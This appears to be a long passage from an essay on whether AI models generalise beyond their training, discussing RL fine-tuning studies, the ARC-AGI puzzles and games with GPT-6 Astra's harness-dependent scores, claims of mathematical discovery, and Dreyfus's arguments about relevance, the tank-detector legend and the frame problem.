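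Most of these reasoning models were trained using reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. To find out what this method adds, Sun and colleagues used it to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on sets of 1,000 problems.

Exploratory generalisation, the ability to solve harder versions of familiar problems, improved most. On logic puzzles, accuracy rose from 30 to 91 per cent at the trained levels of difficulty and reached 83 per cent on harder ones. In geometry, accuracy rose by 31 points at the trained levels and 8 points on harder problems. For greatest common divisors, accuracy at the hardest level stayed at 3 per cent whether training covered two levels of difficulty or four.

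Training on two skills separately usually raised accuracy on their combination by less than 6 percentage points, even when the skills themselves improved greatly. On problems that required a new method, accuracy often remained at zero. On one set of such problems, about the rank of matrices, it fell from 70 to 40 per cent, while accuracy on the familiar version rose by 56 points. Presumably the model had become more likely to use the method that training rewarded.

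These results come from small models and short training. Yue, Chen and colleagues made a more general claim in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025). They let models attempt each problem many times and counted it as solved if any attempt was right. The models trained by reinforcement learning did better than the original models when each had one attempt, but with hundreds of attempts the original models caught up and often overtook them.

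A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose the original model has a 2 per cent chance of solving each of ten problems in one attempt. With 256 attempts, it has a 99.4 per cent chance of solving each one. Reinforcement learning then raises the single-attempt chance to 90 per cent on six of the problems and lowers it to zero on the other four. The trained model solves 54 per cent of the problems on average with one attempt, up from 2 per cent, but it can never solve more than 60 per cent, however many attempts it makes.

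Two groups have disputed what such curves mean. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out that a model can reach a right answer by bad reasoning, especially when it has hundreds of attempts. When they counted only attempts with correct reasoning, the trained models stayed ahead of the originals. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues trained a small model for much longer and on more varied tasks. They report that it solved some problems that the original model failed to solve in any number of attempts. The limit that Yue and colleagues found may therefore depend on how long a model trains and how varied its training tasks are.

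Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) provide further evidence in *Rethinking RL Evaluation* that short reinforcement learning mostly makes existing skills more reliable. They trained one copy of a model on a benchmark's training problems and another on its test problems, then gave both the test. The table shows the results for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model.

| Benchmark | Before | After a tenth of the training problems | After all the training problems | After the test problems themselves |
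|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 68.8% | 73.6% | 74.0% | 74.0% |
| HeadQA (medical exam questions) | 52.2% | 72.9% | 75.2% | 75.6% |

With reinforcement learning, training on the test problems gave almost no advantage over training on the training problems. With supervised training on MATH, the copy trained on the test problems scored 64.2 per cent, but one trained on worked solutions to the training problems scored 42.0. Chen and colleagues conclude that these benchmarks can no longer measure how well reinforcement learning generalises. On two benchmarks, a tenth of the problems was enough for most of the gain, which is also consistent with the model already having the skills. But these scores average over easy and hard problems. When Chen and colleagues separated problems by difficulty, models trained on hard problems did well on easy ones, while those trained on easy problems did poorly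 on hard ones.

The distinction between sharpening old skills and adding new ones is also not always clear. In the earlier route-planning example, a model that got 99 per cent of its steps right completed 82 per cent of 20-step routes, but at 80 per cent per step it would complete only about 1 per cent. Training that only makes each step more reliable can therefore lead a model to usually complete a task it almost never completed before.

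*Knowledge-Creating LLMs* (2026) notes that announcements of discoveries made by language models increased as developers trained the models more directly against checkable results. The timing fits the view that this training widens what models can do, but the models and the systems around them also improved in other ways over the same period.

### Are newer models more specialised?

Reinforcement learning is easiest where a computer can check the answer, so it may improve some skills much more than others. Adam Hunt, a Cambridge researcher, argued in 2026 that the latest models are becoming more specialised, according to The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher bets $100 billion will flow into training data*. He thinks they keep improving at programming and complex mathematics while stagnating or getting worse at writing and simple logic, though he is only about 40 per cent confident of this.

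The same report describes similar views from Andrew Ho, who left OpenAI after eight months. He says models generalise poorly because most economically important skills barely appear in their training data, and that even GPT-5.6 Sol succeeds at only about 30 per cent of complex bioinformatics analyses. Ho is now building datasets to fill such gaps, so he has a commercial interest in the claim.

Uneven progress does not by itself establish specialisation. A model that goes from 50 to 90 per cent in programming and from 50 to 55 in writing is less balanced, but it has improved at both. Hunt's stronger claim holds only if some skills decline. The fall in performance on matrix problems in *OMEGA* shows that training can cause such a decline, but the model was small and practised only one kind of problem.

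If newer models were more specialised, success on one unfamiliar test might also be a weaker predictor of success on another. Boglioni and colleagues measured this relationship for a single task, deciding whether one sentence implies another. The same model's accuracy varied greatly between tests. OPT with 30 billion parameters, fine-tuned on one collection of sentence pairs, got 86 per cent right on a second collection but 49.7 per cent, no better than guessing, on pairs with misleadingly similar wording.

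The correlations between tests, after adjusting for accuracy on familiar data, varied just as much. A correlation of 1 means that two scores always moved together during fine-tuning, and −1 means that they always moved in opposite directions. For OPT models trained on the first collection, the correlation between a general test of implication and the test with misleading wording ranged from −0.64 to 0.36 across four sizes. For those trained on the second collection, it ranged from 0.28 to 0.63. In OLMo2, a newer family, training on the second collection gave correlations of −0.99 at 7 billion parameters, −0.93 at 13 billion and 0.29 at 32 billion for the same two tests.

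Boglioni and colleagues found no sign that these correlations strengthen with size. The correlations were consistently stronger in SmolLM, a 3-billion-parameter model from 2025, than in a 2022 OPT model of similar size, the opposite of what specialisation would predict. A result from one small model on one task is weak evidence either way. Some of the extreme values may also mean little, because the 13-billion-parameter OLMo2 model got only 61 per cent right even on familiar pairs, where guessing would get 50 per cent.

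## Can the newest systems learn tasks unlike any they were trained on?

Adding in base 9 and counting the sisters of Alice's brother are variations on tasks that language models are trained on. It is harder to test models on entirely new kinds of task, because developers can train them on any task once it is published. François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, tried to solve this problem in 2019 with a new definition of intelligence and an accompanying set of puzzles.

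In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because designers can buy skill. They can write good chess into a program by hand, or let it practise for millions of games. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. In simplified form,

intelligence = average over tasks of (skill × generalisation difficulty) / (priors + experience).

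Priors are whatever the system had before learning that helps with the task, and experience is the information it received while learning. Generalisation difficulty is how far the solution needed in the test differs from the simplest one that works in training. If two systems reach the same skill at a task, and one needed a hundredth of the other's priors and experience, that system scores a hundred times higher on the task.

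Chollet defines these quantities in terms of Kolmogorov complexity, so nobody can calculate them exactly. His puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, are a practical substitute. He designed them to give every test-taker very little experience and to make earlier practice useless.

### A few examples and a new grid

Each puzzle consists of pairs of coloured grids, with a rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second. The test-taker typically gets three solved pairs, then a new first grid, and has two attempts to produce the second (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, *ARC Prize 2025*, 2026). Every puzzle has a different rule. The rules assume only "core knowledge", such as objects, counting and simple geometry, which children acquire by about age four.

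*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) shows a puzzle with two solved pairs. In each pair, the first grid contains short red lines, and the second has light-blue diamond shapes drawn symmetrically around them. The test-taker has to work out how each shape depends on its line and then draw the shapes for a new set of lines, with every cell correct. As with the strings of three bits, more than one rule fits the examples, and the test-taker has to choose the one the puzzle's author intended.

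The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet founded with Mike Knoop, now runs the tests and says that people can solve all of the puzzles. This is true of people as a group, but the average person solves fewer. Two testers scored 97 and 98 per cent on the private puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, but Vahdati and colleagues cite a study in which the average online worker solved 77 per cent of a public set. On ARC-AGI-2, a harder version from March 2025, every puzzle was solved by at least two testers, while the average tester solved 60 per cent.

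### From 5 to 96 per cent

For five years, making language models larger hardly helped them solve ARC-AGI puzzles. ARC Prize reported in 2024 that GPT-4o solved 5 per cent of an unpublished set of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 14 per cent. A program that searched through combinations of hand-written operations had already reached about 20 per cent in 2020. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that even the newest base models, which answer without test-time reasoning, still did poorly in March 2026.

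The scores rose when systems began to do more computation on each puzzle. One method, test-time training, continues to train the network on a puzzle's solved pairs before it answers. The best open-source entry in the 2024 competition used it to reach 53.5 per cent. OpenAI's models used another method, test-time reasoning. Its first reasoning model, o1-preview, scored 18 per cent, but a preview version of its successor, o3, scored 75 per cent at about $200 a puzzle and 88 per cent at over $1,000, according to the forum post *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025).

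| System | Parameters | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompressARC (2025) | 76,000 | 20% | 4% |
| Tiny Recursive Model (2025) | 7 million | 45% | 8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | unpublished | 93.0% | 68.8% |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think (2026) | unpublished | 96% | 84.6% |

These scores come from different sets of puzzles, so small differences mean little. Vahdati and colleagues conclude that every type of system loses half to two-thirds of its score between ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, which they take as evidence of a basic weakness at combining rules. But in their own figures, Gemini 3 Deep Think lost only about an eighth, though it spent almost twice as much on each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle.

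The first two rows show that a network can do fairly well on ARC-AGI-1 with very few parameters. Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model keeps a draft answer and a separate list of numbers that holds its intermediate work. It updates these numbers several times using the puzzle and the current draft, then uses them to improve the draft, and repeats this whole process up to 16 times. Running the same layers repeatedly lets a small network carry out a long computation.

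CompressARC starts with random parameters for each puzzle and trains only on that puzzle, for about 20 minutes on one graphics card. It searches for the shortest description of the puzzle, including the unknown answer, so its training objective directly includes the preference for simple rules discussed earlier. It solved a fifth of the puzzles.

The two networks are good evidence that GPT-4o's score of 5 per cent was not due to a lack of parameters. But they can only do grid puzzles, and both did badly on ARC-AGI-2, so they don't show that a tiny network could match the best commercial systems.

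### Practice that replaces adaptation

Chollet designed the puzzles so that nobody could prepare for them, but the Foundation now thinks developers have in effect prepared their systems. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how this could happen. A developer asks a model to invent and solve puzzles in the same format, checks the solutions automatically, and trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct ones. After millions of such puzzles, a private test puzzle will probably resemble several the model has practised. The model then needs much less adaptation, or none, even though it has never seen that puzzle.

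The Foundation's evidence comes from the written reasoning of Gemini 3 Deep Think. The model received the puzzles as grids of integers, and the prompt mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor colours. Yet in its reasoning the model called 3 "green" and 6 "magenta", the colours ARC-AGI assigns to those numbers.

This shows that the model's training data included ARC-AGI material, but not how much. The public puzzles and their colour code have been online since 2019, and a model could have learned the code from a few web pages. Chollet and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much training on such material raised the scores, or whether developers did it on purpose. It certainly helped in the open competition, where the winning team in 2025 reached 24 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 with a network of 4 billion parameters. According to Vahdati and colleagues, the winners needed hundreds of thousands of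 artificial examples.

The Foundation concludes more broadly that these models reason well only in fields where they have enough knowledge, whereas human reasoning has no such limit. The claim about humans is too strong. In a card test devised by the psychologist Peter Wason, most people fail to check a rule about letters and numbers correctly, but far more succeed when a rule of the same form is about the legal drinking age. Human reasoning therefore also depends on familiar content, though perhaps to a different degree than the models' reasoning does.

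### Games without instructions

In March 2026 the Foundation replaced the static puzzles with ARC-AGI-3, a collection of 135 small games. Each game appears as a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The player has at most five keys, an undo button and the option of clicking on a cell, and the screen changes only when the player acts. The player gets no instructions and has to find out by experiment what the keys do and how to win. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

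The designers avoided numbers, letters and conventions such as green for "go", and tried to avoid resemblance to existing video games. They also checked the games against each other by asking whether one program could play two of them and be no more than half the combined length of two separate programs. For example, if separate programs for two games take 300 lines each and a single 300-line program can play both, the games are probably too similar. This is a sensible way to measure novelty within the collection, but it cannot measure how far a game is from a model's training data, which the Foundation has never seen.

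The Foundation published 25 of the games as a demonstration. It holds back 55 for testing commercial models and another 55 for its competition. It made the withheld games harder than the published ones and deliberately different from them.

The Foundation set a human standard by having ten members of the public try each of 414 candidate games, and it kept only those that at least two people completed on first sight. For each level, it ranks the people who finished from fewest actions to most. The baseline is the number of actions taken by the person at or just below the middle of that ranking, such as third out of four or five. If the baseline is h actions and the AI takes a, its score for the level is (h/a)², with a cap for unusually short solutions. Taking twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25 per cent, and taking ten times as many scores 1 per cent. Later levels count for more,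 so in a game with five levels, the first is worth a fifteenth of the total.

A score on ARC-AGI-3 is therefore not the percentage of games solved. An AI that finished only the first of five levels in every game, using five times as many actions as the baseline, would score (1/5)² × 1/15, or 0.27 per cent. Matching the baseline on those first levels would raise its score to 6.7 per cent.

The best models at first scored below 1 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives a top score of 0.37 per cent, for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. After the Foundation revised the scoring in April, the top score was 0.50 per cent, for Claude Opus 4.6, which had solved 93 per cent of ARC-AGI-1.

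An experiment at Duke University helps to explain this. After studying a few of the public games, researchers there built a harness, the software that passes information between a model and a task. The harness raised Opus 4.6's score from zero to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game, but on another game the model scored zero with or without it. The model could evidently read the grids and send valid moves, but it lacked a strategy, and the one that people had supplied for some games did not work in others.

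### GPT-6 Astra with and without its memory

Scores rose quickly over the following six months. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8 per cent and Claude Opus 5 30.2 per cent. In September, OpenAI's new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 62.7 per cent in one test and 99.9 per cent in another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

The two tests used the same unpublished games but different harnesses. With the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra carries forward only the notes it writes after each move. The Provider Adapter uses memory features that OpenAI built for its own models. These features keep the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condense the record when it gets too long. The table shows Astra's scores at each setting for the amount of reasoning before a move.

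| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra did almost equally well at every level of reasoning when its memory was intact. More reasoning usually helped when it lacked that memory, but never enough to match its performance with it. Astra's parameters are the same in both columns, so it did worse in the Standard harness mainly because it lost track of what it had already worked out.

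Limited memory had probably held back earlier models too. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that the same two features greatly improved GPT-5.6 Sol's results. Sol completed all six levels of one game in which no leading model had got past the first. The scores below 1 per cent in March may therefore have understated how well those models could learn.

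Comparing scores from different harnesses can also exaggerate Astra's progress. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8, although Sol had used the Standard harness. The fair comparison is between their Standard scores, 62.7 and 7.8, which is still a very large improvement in a few months.

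ARC Prize prefers the Standard harness for comparing companies, and argues that a truly general system should manage with it. The Provider Adapter seems fairer for comparing Astra with people, because a person playing one of these games remembers what they were thinking a minute ago without having to write it down. The adapter also contains no advice about the games, unlike the harness from Duke.

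### Fewer moves than people

With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of the games' levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer per level on average. The median covers only people who finished the level, so it is a stricter standard than the median of everyone who tried. Astra's result contradicts the Foundation's expectation, before it launched the games, that an AI might finish them but would need many more actions than a person.

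Astra's notes suggest how it managed this. For each game, it made up a compact notation to record where objects were, what each control did and which steps to take in what order. A system trying moves at random would have no use for such notes and would take far more actions.

The comparison favours Astra in some ways, though. The testers earned $5 for each game they completed and nothing for saving moves, so they had little reason to think long before pressing a key. Astra's reasoning doesn't count as actions, however long it takes. Its best run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games, whereas the Foundation paid people about $13 per attempt before bonuses.

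A more serious problem is that Chollet's definition divides skill by both priors and experience, but the number of actions measures only the experience a player gains during the game. Everything Astra learned in training counts as priors, so the score leaves it out. Someone who had already played a million similar games would also need very few moves.

The Foundation tries to exclude systems that developers have specially prepared for its games, but it cannot inspect OpenAI's training data. The public games had been available for six months by September, so any developer could have studied them and generated thousands more like them. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the company did this, and they could not tell from the scores.

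Even so, Astra cannot have just memorised answers in practice, because the test games were private and unlike the public ones. It had to work out the rules and goal of each game, and it did so almost perfectly across 55 games. Because its training data is secret, it is unclear how far this ability extends. If Astra practised exploring thousands of small grid games, it may do much worse in a setting where it has had no such practice.

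The clearest evidence about a new kind of task comes from models that developers finished before anyone knew what the task would be. The models of March 2026 come close, since only a few preview games were public before then. They scored below 1 per cent on the games, despite doing well on the older puzzles. We would expect such low scores if the Foundation's explanation about dense practice is right, although the lack of memory between moves could partly account for them.

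TNW reports that OpenAI used the 99.9 per cent score to announce that artificial general intelligence, or AGI, had arrived. The Foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and it does not claim that Astra has this ability. Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". The Foundation had said at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove that a system was AGI. The games are small, their rules are fixed and involve no chance, and each has a definite goal. Little that people do outside games is like this.

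Chollet had nevertheless said in the spring that any rapid rise in scores would be real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. The Foundation still holds that view and calls Astra a marked step forward. It is now considering what a successor to ARC-AGI-3 should test, including whether AI can improve itself and innovate without a set goal.

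TNW reports that Claude Opus 5 has since matched Astra's result, completing every level with a harness built by Nvidia. The ability therefore does not depend on whatever OpenAI put into Astra's training.

### Problems that nobody had solved

Open problems in mathematics offer a kind of novelty that outsiders can check, because even secret training data cannot contain a proof that nobody has found. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, which dates from the 1970s. It concerns networks of points and lines in which removing any single line leaves connected points connected. The conjecture is that one can always choose closed loops that together use every line exactly twice. In a cube, for example, the loops around the six faces do this, because each edge borders two faces. The hard part is proving this for every such network, including those that cannot be drawn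 as a solid with faces.

People can easily mistake a solved problem for an open one. In October 2025, OpenAI staff announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that lists these problems, replied that "open" on his site meant only that he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had done a useful literature search, finding existing papers that contained the answers.

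Even a real proof may combine known methods in a new way, which would be impressive compositional generalisation rather than a new way of thinking. It is also hard to tell how often models succeed, because companies announce the problems their models solve and seldom list the ones they fail to solve. The ARC-AGI games give a better measure of this, because the Foundation chooses them and reports the average score over all of them.

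Mathematics also suits current systems unusually well. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that reasoning models can automate a field if they have enough knowledge of it and their answers can be checked exactly. Mathematicians have written down much of what they know, and computers can check proofs written in a formal language. Success in mathematics is therefore consistent with the Foundation's view that reasoning depends on knowledge. In January 2026, Chollet and colleagues still considered it science fiction for a machine to adapt efficiently enough to produce paradigm-shifting innovation.

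Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, makes a related argument in *LLMs can't jump*. He starts from Albert Einstein's description of scientific thinking as an intuitive leap from experience to basic principles, followed by logical deduction. Zahavy argues that language models can do the deduction but not the leap. On this view, proving an old conjecture is weak evidence of creativity, because someone else has already supplied the concepts and the question.

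The ARC-AGI-3 games require a small leap of this kind, since the player has to work out unstated rules from observations. Astra could do that. But the designers chose rules that an ordinary person can guess within about 20 minutes, using ideas that every child has, whereas Einstein's theory of gravity needed an idea that hardly anyone would have guessed. Rediscovering that theory now would not show that a model can make such a leap, because its training text contains thousands of explanations of the theory. The test would need a model trained only on text written before 1915.

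## Must a learner know in advance what is relevant?

People can guess the rules of an ARC-AGI-3 game because they mostly agree about what to notice. An object that moves when they press a key probably matters, and the exact number of grey cells in the background probably doesn't. They share a criterion of relevance, a standard for which features of a situation, and which similarities between situations, should guide their response. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an operations researcher, argued that a neural network would lack this standard unless it closely resembled a human being. They made this argument in *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (1988) and *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do* (1992).

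### Who decides what counts as the same type?

Put together from the two papers, the argument runs as follows.

1. An intelligent network must generalise. After enough examples that pair certain inputs with an output, it must give the same output for further inputs of the same type.
2. The examples do not determine the type. If the network gives an unexpected answer, we can say that it failed to generalise, or that it was using a different definition of the type all along.
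3. A designer can fix the type by building a network that can only reach certain generalisations. But then the intelligence is the designer's, and the network cannot adapt to contexts the designer did not plan for.
4. If nobody fixes the type, the network may generalise in ways that no human would.
5. A network that is to generalise as people do must therefore share whatever gives people their common sense of what is reasonable.

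The second step is the problem that Goodman's emeralds illustrate. Dreyfus and Dreyfus give the example of number sequences in intelligence tests. The sequence 2, 4, 8 could continue with 16, if each number doubles, or with 14, if the gaps grow by two. Test-setters can mark one answer as correct only because most people find the same continuation simple.

The third step is more open to question. Dreyfus and Dreyfus accept that a restricted network can learn the right rule in a toy problem, where everyone agrees on what a reasonable generalisation is. They object that much of human intelligence consists in generalising differently in different contexts. For instance, a network that responded to every tick in the same way, wherever it appeared, might be good at finding ticks, but it could not read a questionnaire, where the position of the tick is the answer. This is a good objection to narrow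 restrictions, but it does not show that every bias a designer builds in is too narrow.

Their conclusion also became stronger between the two papers. In 1988 they wrote that "perhaps" a network must share the size, architecture and initial connections of the human brain. In 1992 they dropped the "perhaps" and added socialisation as a requirement. They illustrated the stronger claim with a story about tanks.

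### The legend of the tank detector

As Dreyfus and Dreyfus tell it, the US Army wanted a network that could find tanks among trees. Researchers photographed a wood without tanks and then the same wood with tanks partly hidden in it. The trained network could tell the two sets apart, even on photographs the researchers had held back from training. But it failed completely on new photographs of the same wood. Someone later noticed that the original pictures without tanks were taken on a cloudy day and those with tanks on a sunny one, so the network had learned to detect shadows instead of tanks.

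Dreyfus and Dreyfus call this a "legend", and it almost certainly is one. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects many versions, which differ on the decade, the country, whether the tanks were American, Soviet or made of plywood, and whether the network had detected the weather, the time of day or how the film was developed. *Detecting Tanks* notes that even the earliest known sources call the story a legend or possibly apocryphal. Hubert Dreyfus nevertheless told it as fact in a 1992 book.

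In 1964, Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall described a real project of this kind, a layered network for recognising tanks in aerial photographs. Kanal recalled in 1991 that it had worked well enough for the army to classify the final reports, and he mentioned no failure. The detail about the weather seems to have come from the computer scientist Edward Fredkin, whose email on the subject appears in *Machine Learning and Unintended Consequences*. Fredkin remembered hearing a talk in Los Angeles in the early 1960s about a tank-detecting network, after which he suggested that the network had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones.

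*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* argues that people who retold this remark turned a possible flaw into an actual one. That is plausible, though nobody has shown that Fredkin heard Kanal and Randall's talk. An earlier report on their project describes a processing step that compares each point of a photograph with its neighbours, which removes the effect of overall brightness. If a point has a brightness of 60 and its neighbours 50, the difference is 10, and it stays 10 when the whole picture is made 30 units brighter.

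Networks do make this kind of mistake, as when one recognised hospitals by a metal token. But even if the tank story were true, it would not support Dreyfus and Dreyfus's conclusion. A few photographs of tanks on cloudy days would have eliminated the weather rule, and the network would not have needed a human brain or upbringing.

### The frame problem

Hubert Dreyfus had earlier made a similar argument against symbolic AI, in which programs store facts as sentences and reason about them by explicit rules. His argument concerned what philosophers call the frame problem, which began as a technical difficulty in logic, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem*. Suppose a program has one rule that painting an object changes its colour and another that moving an object changes its position. If it paints a red object blue and then moves it into the garden, it cannot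 conclude that the object is still blue, because neither rule excludes the possibility that moving an object also changes its colour. Stating every such non-effect takes almost one extra rule for each pair of an action and a property, or nearly 100,000 rules for 100 actions and 1,000 properties. Logicians have largely solved this with a default rule that things stay as they are unless there is evidence of a change.

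Philosophers see a wider problem, which Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, defines as explaining how a system without magical powers can be sensitive to what is relevant in a context. Suppose a robot takes a cup from a cupboard. It has to update its record of where the cup is, and of any spoon in it, but not its record of the date. It can't check every fact each time it moves. Telling it to check only the relevant facts doesn't help, because relevance depends on the task. It matters that the robot can now fill the cup if it is making tea, or that it can now reach the shelf underneath if it is cleaning the cupboard. Dreyfus argued that rules for relevance lead to a regress, because the robot has to recognise the context before it can apply them, and it can only do that by picking out relevant features using some wider context.

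The philosopher Jerry Fodor connected the frame problem to Goodman's problem. He defined a "fridgeon" as any particle that exists while his fridge is switched on. Switching the fridge on then changes a property of every particle in the universe, so the default rule that most things stay the same works only if somebody has already excluded such properties.

A neural network has no list of sentences to search, but some philosophers argue that the frame problem arises for networks too. In 1988, Dreyfus and Dreyfus thought that the related problem of common sense might be "looming on the neural net horizon". Transformers seem to avoid the regress. Attention takes all the parts of the input into account at once, so a transformer doesn't need to identify the context before it can apply a rule for relevance. But training may not teach it to give each part the right weight, and an irrelevant remark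 was enough to mislead models in Mirzadeh and colleagues' word problems.

### Needs, a body and a culture

Dreyfus and Dreyfus thought that people find things relevant because they have purposes. To learn humanlike associations from its own experience, they thought, a network would need to share human needs, desires and emotions, have a humanlike body that could be injured, and pick up goals from a culture. They drew on the philosophers Martin Heidegger and Ludwig Wittgenstein, who held that everyday understanding is mostly skill. For example, a carpenter uses a hammer in a workshop full of other tools, jobs and customers without having to represent any of this as a set of facts.

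In *Two Approaches to Artificial Intelligence*, an undergraduate essay, Gracilla (1993) accepts this as a criticism of symbolic AI but not of neural networks. He argues that even if nobody can build up human understanding from meaningless elements, it doesn't follow that understanding depends on an entire human culture. One of his examples is a network that learns to predict the weather from past conditions. It can learn this without fearing getting wet, because its predictions can be checked against the weather that follows.

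Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, agrees that purposes matter but doesn't think they have to be human. In *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 interview published by Patel, he says that without a goal there is no right or wrong, or better or worse. But he says the reward can be anything, such as winning at chess or, for a squirrel, getting nuts.

Even a goal does not settle what is relevant. The CoinRun agent had a goal throughout its training, but its rewards fitted "reach the coin" and "go to the right end" equally well. Human needs are ambiguous in the same way. A liking for sweetness led our ancestors to ripe fruit, and it now leads people to sweets. A creature's needs determine which outcomes are good for it, but it still has to generalise from the occasions when it met them.

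Hubert Dreyfus did not think having a body was enough to recognise what is relevant. He said Rodney Brooks's robots, which moved around real rooms without an internal model of them, responded only to fixed features of their surroundings and not to changes in significance. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he preferred the neuroscientist Walter Freeman's account of the brain, in which past experience forms the patterns that classify possible responses. If that account is right, much of what people find relevant is learned.

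### Rules first, then experience

In 1992, Dreyfus and Dreyfus also proposed a way to train networks, based on how people become experts. A beginner at chess follows rules about features that anyone can see, such as how many pieces each side has. A more experienced player notices things that depend on the whole position, such as weakness on the king's side. A master simply sees the right move. Dreyfus and Dreyfus doubted that masters find it by looking up similar past games, partly because that method doesn't specify what counts as similar.

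They suggested training a network in the same order, so that it first acquired a beginner's concepts and massive experience then adjusted its connections. They hoped this would explain why experts tend to agree despite having met different cases, since most learned the same basics first. They also hoped it would reduce what is now called underspecification in networks. But they admitted that nobody knew how to put a concept like "weakness on the king's side" into a network.

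Later experiments suggest that a shared starting point is not enough. McCoy and colleagues' BERT runs started from the same pretrained parameters but still differed widely on sentences whose subject and object had been swapped. McCoy and Griffiths came closer to the proposal by first training a network on languages sampled from a theory of language, but the network still failed on long strings that a person who knew the rule would find easy.

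Dreyfus and Dreyfus saw no theoretical reason why a network could not master chess, where bodily needs and social skills matter little. DeepMind's AlphaZero later did so, but by a different method from the one they had in mind. It learned by playing against itself, and its designers gave it the rules but no advice from human players. Sutton, who plays chess, told Patel he was impressed by how patiently it gives up pieces for a better position. A beginner who had learned to judge a position by counting pieces would have to unlearn that rule to play this way.

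### Learning relevance from earlier tasks

Earlier tasks can fix the type, so the choice is not only between a designer who fixes it and a network left to chance. Suppose a medical record has 100 yes-or-no entries and each disease depends on exactly one of them. If the entries are unrelated and each is equally likely to be yes or no, a wrong entry matches the diagnoses of m patients with probability 1/2^m. The learner then needs 11 patients before the expected number of wrong entries that match every diagnosis falls below 0.05. Now suppose it has already studied 50 other diseases, each of which depended on one of the same four entries. If it has learned from those diseases to consider only these four entries, it needs only six patients.

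Networks can learn this way. Those that Feinman studied acquired a preference for shape by learning to recognise objects, and Lake and Baroni's network learned to combine new words by practising on thousands of invented languages. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* argues that a mistake like the one in the tank story is unlikely today, because image networks usually learn to recognise many kinds of object before anyone adapts them to a special task, and a trick such as measuring brightness won't work for all of those kinds.

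The argument is reasonable but overstated. Sagawa and colleagues' Waterbirds network started from pretrained parameters and still relied on the background to classify many birds.

Earlier tasks can also mislead. If the next disease depends on an entry outside the familiar four, a learner that has discarded the other 96 will never find it, while one that only prefers the four can still find it after seeing more patients. Dreyfus and Dreyfus could also reply that the same problem recurs when the learner has to judge which tasks are alike. Fifty diseases don't determine which future tasks are of the same type, just as a set of photographs doesn't determine what counts as a tank. The learner therefore still needs a bias about how tasks resemble each other, though this can be much more general than a bias about diseases.

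### What human text passes on

For language models, the most important earlier task is predicting human text. People mostly write about what they find relevant, using human categories. A model that learns to predict this text should therefore pick up many human judgements of relevance, and there is good evidence that it does. Pretrained models handled SCAN's "jump" far better than networks trained from scratch. Even some of their strangest mistakes follow human categories. The model that learned outdated bird names then answered as if it were living in the nineteenth century, which nobody intended, but readers can understand how the names suggest the period.

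Pretraining gives a network something like the socialisation on the 1992 list, even though the network has neither a human body nor a brain's architecture. This is strong evidence that a network can share some of our sense of what is reasonable without having everything on that list.

The resemblance has limits. A person who can add in base 10 knows that the procedure still applies in base 9, whereas GPT-4 mostly got such sums wrong. Many models had all the skills needed for the problem of Alice's brother but did not reliably use them when the problem required it. Text also leaves out much of what people know. Dreyfus and Dreyfus quote the philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz, who observed that the most important skills in every trade were "as yet unwritten". Leibniz thought that people could write these skills down as theories, which Dreyfus and Dreyfus thought was generally impossible.

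Sutton raised a different objection when Patel suggested that imitating human text gives a model a good prior for learning from experience. He replied that a prior has to be an initial belief about some truth, whereas a language model learns what a person would say, and nothing in its normal use shows it whether that was the right thing to say. Patel pointed to models that had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where answers can be right or wrong. Sutton answered that mathematics is a matter of computation, while the consequences of acting in the physical world have to be learned.

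A prior can be useful if it makes later learning faster, even if Sutton is right that text is a poor source of knowledge about the consequences of actions. Reinforcement learning on mathematics rewards correct answers, so it can't begin until the model produces some. Pretraining on text makes the model produce them often enough for this learning to work.

### What evolution supplies

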